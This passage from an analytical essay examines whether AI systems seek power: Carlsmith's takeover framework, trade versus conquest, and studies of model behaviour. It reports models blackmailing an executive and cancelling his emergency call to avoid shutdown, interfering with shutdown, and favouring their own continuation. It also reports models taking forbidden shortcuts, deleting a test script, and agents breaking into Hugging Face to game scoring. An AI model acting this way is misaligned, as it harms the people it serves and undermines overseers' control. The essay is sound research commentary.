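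For the same reason, the scheme fails with an AI that is nearly certain it could take over, because no promise of payment would seem as reliable. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope that deals with earlier, weaker systems would help people make the later ones safe. They also warn against making an AI too cautious, because an extremely risk-averse one might choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over working for a 51% chance of $394. No one yet knows whether developers can train the right amount of caution into a system, or whether it would persist when the stakes became enormous.

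### Carlsmith's framework

To analyze whether an agent would seize power, Carlsmith compares its best plan that involves seizing power with its best plan that doesn't. The agent's choice depends on its chance of success and on four of its attitudes, not only on how much it would gain.

- Satisfaction ($S$) is how much the agent values its best plan that doesn't involve seizing power.
- Ambition ($A$), in Carlsmith's narrower sense, is how much it values the power it would end up with.
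- Inhibition ($I$) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- Failure aversion ($F$) is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

If $p$ is the chance of success, the agent should make the attempt, roughly, when

$$p(A-I)-(1-p)F>S$$

Carlsmith doesn't give this formula, and he notes in his earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that the attitudes may not combine so simply. But the formula helps with his example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million. If she succeeded, she would have to abandon her normal life and live abroad under another name.

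Suppose her job is worth 3 to her, the money 10, her dislike of lying and stealing 2, and her dislike of getting caught 8. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth $0.5\times8-0.5\times8=0$, which is less than her job is worth, so she doesn't steal. She would be tempted only if her chance of success were above about 69%. If she liked her job twice as much, she would need about 88%, and if she had no scruples, about 61%. An employer could therefore make theft less likely by improving security, raising her pay or hiring honest people, and none of these measures has to be perfect. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of AI systems, and that people discussing AI safety focus too much on the extremes of trusting a system with any amount of power or assuming the worst about its motives.

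The framework applies only to agents that can make and carry out plans, and that care about results over a long enough period. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would help.

Carlsmith uses the framework to explain why the classic argument for AI takeover seems so strong to its supporters. They tend to imagine a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If $p$ is close to 1, failure aversion hardly matters, and if there are many routes, the system can probably find one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. It then needs only a slight preference for having taken over to attempt a takeover. This fits Tarsney's finding that nearly absolute power would tempt agents with very different goals.

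If takeover is risky, or possible only by a few routes, the details of what the system wants matter much more. Even an easy takeover may have a disappointing result. As Carlsmith points out, someone might like to be handed a peaceful kingdom, but not want it if the only way to take it would leave it a nuclear wasteland.

### Trade and lawful means

An AI may be able to get much of what it wants without seizing power. In a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could seek the legal right to own its labour, sell its services and buy paperclips in enormous numbers. War is expensive and may fail, and an aggressor would have to fight everyone with something to lose, including other AIs. Barnett also observed that most people on Earth don't share his values, yet they have not violently disempowered him.

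Another commenter replied that the classic argument's assumption that takeover is easy rules out these drawbacks. Barnett answered that takeover could be easy and still not be worthwhile, because its advantage over compromise may shrink as takeover gets easier.

Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount. It could get 30% of the world's resources through trade, or fight for all of them in a war that would destroy a fifth. War is the better choice if its chance of winning, $p$, is above 37.5% ($0.8p>0.3$). Suppose the AI later becomes much stronger, so that it could get 90% through trade and a war would destroy only 1%. War is now better only if $p$ is above about 91%. The required chance has risen, as Barnett rightly says it can, but the AI's actual chance of winning has probably risen too, perhaps to 99%, and then it would fight for the remaining tenth. An AI satisfied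 with fewer resources would have settled for trade much earlier.

Even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. People sometimes appeal to this economic principle, called comparative advantage, but it only shows that trade can be better than no trade, not that it is better than taking the other party's land. When tractors arrived, horses could still pull ploughs, but on most farms their work no longer paid for their keep. Legal rights also depend on someone being able to enforce them. So the case for lawful means is strong while many agents have similar power, but weakens as one outgrows the rest.

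Carlsmith isn't convinced that a single system will get so far ahead. Other AIs, including its own predecessors, would already exist and could help guard it. An AI that needed allies to take over would also have to share what it gained with them. But people would then depend on their AI guards not to join forces against them or go rogue one by one. Carlsmith expects this vulnerability to be much harder to avoid than a single dominant machine.

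Lawful conduct can also do enormous harm. The commenter who replied to Barnett imagined AIs that bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution and then cover the sea floor with self-replicating factories until the oceans boil. Barnett said he would count that as violent and unlawful unless bribery were legal, so the commenter suggested replacing the bribes with legal lobbying. Barnett's argument gives an ambitious agent a reason to avoid war, but such an agent might still buy control of the planet. He had already conceded that the argument doesn't cover people handing over control peacefully and voluntarily.

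### Whether modest goals expand

Carlsmith discusses a simplified version of an example from Bostrom, in which an AI's only task is to make at least one paperclip. The AI makes one but can't be completely certain it has succeeded, so it takes over the world to keep checking and to make spares. If this reasoning is right, even a modest goal becomes ambitious when the agent pursuing it is capable enough, because the agent can always make success a little more certain.

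Certainty can nearly always increase, but the conclusion follows only if increasing it takes almost no effort or risk. Carlsmith points out that the plan looks much less appealing if the attempt has even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. Easier and safer ways to become more certain also make takeover less attractive. Suppose the AI starts out 99% sure, and each recount removes nine tenths of its remaining doubt. After three recounts it is 99.999% sure, and a takeover attempt would have to be more reliable than that to be worth making.

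A second motive can also outweigh the extra certainty that taking over the world would bring. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. A takeover would mean a month away from home, so they stay and accept a little doubt about the paperclip.

A long time horizon can make a modest goal so hard to satisfy that a takeover becomes worth attempting. Suppose the AI wants its paperclip to last 1,000 years, and ordinary safekeeping carries a 0.1% risk of loss each year. The paperclip will survive with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If control of the planet would make it perfectly safe, the AI should attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 37%, even if failure would mean losing the paperclip at once. Over 10,000 years, ordinary safekeeping almost certainly fails, and a one in 20,000 chance of success would be enough.

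Much depends on how far ahead real systems will care about results. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic argument, because many jobs people want AI systems to do are short. Others, such as growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio, are longer, though still finite. But a system could end up with a longer horizon than its designers intended, for example if it learned to avoid harm and counted harm in the distant future.

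### Whether intelligence makes agents more coherent

Yudkowsky and others have argued that more intelligent agents will behave more like maximisers of a single goal. If an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can take three pennies from it and leave it with the drink it started with. An intelligent agent would presumably notice this and correct its preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

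The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that we can predict almost nothing about what an agent will do from its coherence alone. For example, a robot that only ever twitches maximises a utility function that gives the highest score to histories in which it twitches. To predict more, we also need to know that the agent cares about something like money or territory. Developers may well train systems to care about such things, but then the ambition comes from the training.

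Thornley made a different objection in 2023. The theorem requires that an agent can compare any two options, and he argued that an agent can violate this condition without exposing itself to a sure loss. Consider a woman who can't rank a job in law against one in music, even if the law salary goes up slightly. She could end up worse off by swapping the better-paid law job for the music job, and then the music job for a worse-paid law job. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such agents often have an incentive to make their preferences more complete, so it is still unclear how long incomplete preferences would last in a very capable agent.

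A perfectly coherent agent may have little ambition. The agent that gambles its last unit on a 1% chance and the agent that holds out for 63% are both coherent, because each maximises expected value, and they differ only in what they value.

### The "hot mess" experiments

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He had asked separate groups of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. One group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that another group ranked as more intelligent. These rankings reflect people's impressions, but he and others have since tested AI systems directly.

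Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

A clock that is always five minutes fast has only bias, while one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow but right on average has only variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. This share can grow even as models improve. If a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, its error is 10 and its error-incoherence is 10%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, its error is only 2, but its error-incoherence is 50%.

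Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions explain part of this, since models spend longer on them. But when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer ones, although they were about equally accurate.

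Size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

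Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a reasonable extrapolation for tasks like the ones they tested, but weaker evidence about ambition. Most of their measurements required a known right answer, so they could hardly reveal a goal that a system pursued in some other way. A burglar who tries a different window every night is inconsistent by one measure, but he is still trying to get into the house. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train systems towards a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink.

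The results are more relevant to whether a system could carry out an ambitious plan. Taking over a planet would presumably require a very long series of actions, and a system whose errors accumulated along the way might fail however strongly it pursued the goal. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. But a system acting in the world usually can't go back and try the same step several times. It would need other ways to catch its mistakes, and the researchers expect some of these to reduce incoherence too.

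## Power-seeking in the behaviour of AI systems

A system that makes too many mistakes to carry out an ambitious plan might still attempt one, so researchers look for early attempts in language models already in use. Some studies test whether a model can reason about power, and others record whether its answers express a desire to gain power or keep running. A third group tests whether a model acts to gain power, which requires giving it a task and a way to gain power while working on it.

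A model can do any one of these without the others. For example, a model that has learned to deny any wish to survive might still disable an off switch that interrupts its work.

### Reasoning about power

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow, reasoned about what the other side believed, and predicted what it would do next. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though the models did sometimes reduce the level of violence.

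Studies of word ratings did not show whether a model could follow a struggle as it unfolds and plan around it. The models Payne tested evidently could, at least in a written simulation. Their refusal to give way is harder to interpret because Payne had already assigned them to opposing sides, and a person playing a head of state in a war game may also hold out longer than in real life. We would learn more about what the models prefer if they could choose between the contest and something else.

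InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written tasks, also tests reasoning. A second AI model judges whether the tested model's answers contain reasoning associated with goals such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. The tested model only writes answers, so a high score doesn't establish that it has such a goal or would act on it.

### What models say they want

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues asked language models many questions about their preferences. Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and further training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. Developers have since trained models to deny such motives, so direct questions are now less informative.

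*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's advice about replacing an AI system depended on which system the model was told it was. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that did slightly better on standard tests. Each model gave advice twice on the same figures, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model favoured keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second.

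Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models often brought up switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

This may be a bias towards self-preservation, but the models would produce the same pattern if they argued for whichever role they were given, as a lawyer does for a client. They had received both roles moments earlier, and neither answer affected whether they would really keep running. More reasoning also reduced the bias. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. If the models were working out that survival is useful, we might expect more reasoning to strengthen the bias. It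 looks more like a quick habit of taking one's own side, which a model can correct when it reflects.

What a model says also depends on how people approach it. Chorrocks's essay *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive* describes how Anthropic interviewed its model Claude Opus 3 before retiring it in 2026. The model said it was "at peace" and asked for somewhere to publish its reflections. This does not show that it had no wish to survive, because a gentle interview invites such answers, much as a threatening one invites defiance.

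### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", published in June 2025, is probably the best-known test of how models act. As chorrocks recounts it, the researchers put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80%, and Llama 4 in 12%. In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the models cancelled his emergency call 60% of the time on average.

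These numbers describe behaviour in scenes that researchers had adjusted until the behaviour appeared. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Anthropic researchers list their adjustments. Adjusting scenes like this is a reasonable way to find out whether a model's safeguards can fail, but it tells us much less about how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, or why. If researchers search for a scene that produces blackmail and then remove the threat to the model, the rate of blackmail will probably fall even if the threat had no special importance, because almost any change moves the scene away from the version they selected.

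In a separate study in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple maths problems and tested whether they would interfere with being shut down. Several often did. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the results and attributed much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. When a model is told to finish its problems and warned that it will be shut down, it is unclear which takes priority. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this kind of behaviour to instrumental convergence rather than a survival instinct. That may well be right, but a confused attempt to follow instructions could look the same as the pursuit of a goal.

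### Ordinary work with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built less dramatic tests with better comparisons. In *Instrumental Choices*, they gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The researchers varied the conditions one at a time, and the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%).

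| Condition | Attempts with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Models rarely used a permitted shortcut that did not help with the task, but more often used one that did. This is some of the clearest evidence that models take such actions *because* they are useful. Blocking the official route increased shortcut use the most, while telling models that the task was critical made no difference.

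Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In one blocked task, a cloud service was still 500 credits short after the model had made every safe saving. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both could see that the credits would solve the problem, but only GLM-5.1 was willing to take them from another team.

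In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models maintain a Linux computer in runs of ten tasks each. In some runs, they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. They looked for actions beyond what a task required, such as a model giving itself extra privileges or hiding what it had done. An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes began tasks nobody had given it yet, apparently out of confusion. To check that they could detect power-seeking, they also ordered one model to seek power, and the judge flagged every run.

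The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate. Before correction, the rate was 2% without the threat or any mention of review, and 1% with the threat alone. However, Claude Opus 4.6 reacted to the threat by going back to repair earlier failures when its score was close to 70%, and it said openly that this was why.

The models complied less often when a message told them to drop their task because of a security alert. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 60 to 70% of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 40%, although the message contained the correct code. Azarm and colleagues didn't count this as power-seeking. Claude usually treated the alert as a likely trick because it arrived as an ordinary user message. Such caution is sensible in a system that strangers try to manipulate, but a system that doubted every order to stop would be hard to shut down.

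Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models in 11 settings to find which features of a situation make misbehaviour more likely. In one setting, an assistant that sorted messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected over 600,000 samples. Six factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that reasons about means and ends. These included whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and direct instructions about how to behave.

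Strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well. This may not mean that models are only half-strategic, because the non-strategic group includes some powerful influences. Telling a model not to do things people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects, as did telling it to act independently or to consult people. Among the strategic factors, giving the model a goal and creating a conflict with people's goals mattered most. Threats to the model were not among the strongest influences, which counts somewhat against the view that models mainly protect themselves.

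### A break-in for the sake of a score

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they did so mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, hoping to get passing marks on tasks that were often impossible. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

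The agents showed little ambition in scope, time horizon or difficulty of satisfaction, because they sought only a passing mark. The mark concerned one test, mattered only while the test lasted, and left nothing more to gain once they had it. They did account for others in their plans, since they coordinated with one another and tried to predict what the scoring system would accept. An agent can therefore go far beyond its permitted bounds, and do serious harm, in pursuit of an unambitious goal.

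The incident is also relevant to whether modest goals expand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents worked hard to get past a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI would apply. This is a little like the hypothetical AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made its one paperclip. The agents seem to have given little weight to the problems their actions caused for others.

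However, there is little sign that the agents valued the access for its own sake. One important coordinating agent seemed to lose interest when the break-in did not help with scoring, though it may just have reached the end of its run. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

### Rival explanations

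Models' training data contains many stories in which machines resist being switched off. chorrocks argues that a model in a shutdown scenario recognises the story and completes it with the ending its audience expects. Researchers could test this by keeping the scene the same but making resistance useless. Resistance should then continue if the model is completing a story and stop if it is planning. The contrast between useful and useless shortcuts supports the planning explanation, but those tasks contained little drama, so they are weaker evidence about blackmail.

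Another test would be to remove parts of the model's training data and see whether its behaviour changes. The Decoder reports that METR recommends that developers run such experiments. If a model that had never read about rebellious machines still disabled its off switch whenever that helped, science fiction couldn't be the explanation. The model might still have learned from human characters to get what it needs to reach its goals, in which case both imitation and instrumental reasoning would contribute to the behaviour.

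A second possibility is that some scenarios leave a model with hardly any options. The blocked tasks support this, since models used forbidden shortcuts about nine times as often when the official route was closed. In a small follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked attempts, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. A simple reminder of the rules worked just as well. These results don't count against instrumental reasoning, because an agent that reasons about means would also prefer an easy honest route. They suggest that such reasoning seldom leads current models to break rules when honest work would be enough. It would be more worrying if a model regularly took extra resources while the official route was open.

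A model may also suspect that it is being tested, and then either behave better than usual or play along with what looks like a game. Researchers can check for this by changing only what the model believes about being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the Anthropic researchers tried this and that it affected behaviour. In their own benchmark, they found 11 clear mentions of a test among 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the model didn't take the shortcut. Some models could have suspected a test without mentioning it, so the low count is only modestly reassuring.

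Developers reward models for finishing tasks, which may teach the models to keep trying by any available means. In the Linux tests, GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server and then deleted the script that would have tested it. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up after four or five turns and never cheated. Across all models, power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer.

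Researchers could separate this habit from a more general pursuit of power by offering an agent something useless for its present task but helpful for later ones. The habit of finishing would give the agent no reason to accept. The Linux tests came close to this. Models could see the names of all ten tasks and could have kept extra access from one to the next, but they seldom did. The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain by the simplest version of the habit, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents.

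An agent that breaks a rule because that helps it finish a task is already using means to an end, even if training for task completion made it do so. But the experiments leave largely untested the claim of instrumental convergence that agents with very different final goals would seek the same things, because nearly all of them give models the same kind of goal, which is to complete an assigned job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that evidence that models find a shortcut useful for a task doesn't establish such convergence.

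### Whether more capable models seek more power

None of these studies varies capability while holding training constant. The weaker and stronger models being compared usually differ in their data and safety training, and often in their developer. Those differences seem to matter a great deal. For example, the larger and smaller Gemini models took shortcuts at almost the same rate, 16.7% and 17.3%, while the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic took none.

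The available comparisons show no simple trend. Migliarini and colleagues found no clear link between a model's bias towards its own side and its score on a hard science test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that strategic factors became neither more nor less influential as models improved. They also found some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's, but individual models varied a lot.

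*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tested a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on InstrumentalEval at each stage of its later training. In the last part of this training, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics. If a model steadily learned from such rewards that power is useful, the share of its answers with power-seeking reasoning should have kept rising.

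| Stage of training | Share of answers with power-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on checkable answers | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The share rose and then fell to less than half its starting value. The exact percentages are unreliable because two AI judges agreed on only about 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The results also concern training more than capability. The nearest thing here to a test of size alone is a comparison between the 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model scored higher both at the first of these stages (35.5%) and at the end (22.4%). But the gap was only eight answers out of 76 each time, which could easily be chance, and the two models may also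 have been trained differently.

Researchers would also have to separate what a model tries to do from what it is able to do. Grok 4 Fast's clean record in the Linux tests is partly due to how soon it gave up. A better experiment would be to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same rewards, and give each one both helpful and useless shortcuts that it is certainly able to use. If the larger models were more likely to take only the helpful ones, that would suggest that capability strengthens instrumental reasoning, though it would not show whether larger models also break more rules.

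### How human-like the motives are

Carlsmith finds that the power-seeking seen so far mostly seems to serve goals people can recognise, such as being helpful or finishing the task, or to come from a recognisable persona that the model has adopted. Some of it might instead reflect a drive for power or survival that began as a means and became an end in itself. He thinks nobody has yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, but that this could change fast.

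Carlsmith suggests that learning from human writing is part of the reason. Models acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so those concepts can shape their motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. He also complains that people who worry about AI tend to count each incident of bad behaviour as evidence while ignoring the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations. He still thinks it plausible that the motives of current models would look quite alien if we understood them better.

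He thinks that, for safety, whether a model reliably rejects opportunities to go rogue matters more than whether its motives are human. GPT-5.5 gave a small example in the blocked budget task when it left the credits alone, which we can observe without knowing whether it felt any scruple.

A related argument is that present models are not maximisers. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) points out that language models became much better at reasoning without becoming single-minded, apparently because they learned by imitating people. The article says it is hard to imagine such a model endlessly recounting paperclips, and treats this as evidence against instrumental convergence.

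The low rates in ordinary work support their description of the models. But an agent can seek power as a means without being a maximiser, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face for a passing mark showed a year later. AI Frontiers also warned that newer models learn partly from rewards for correct answers, as AlphaZero learned from winning games, and that this could pull them away from human ways of pursuing goals. The OLMo-3 results are mildly reassuring on this, but they come from small models' written answers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were far more capable and could act for days.
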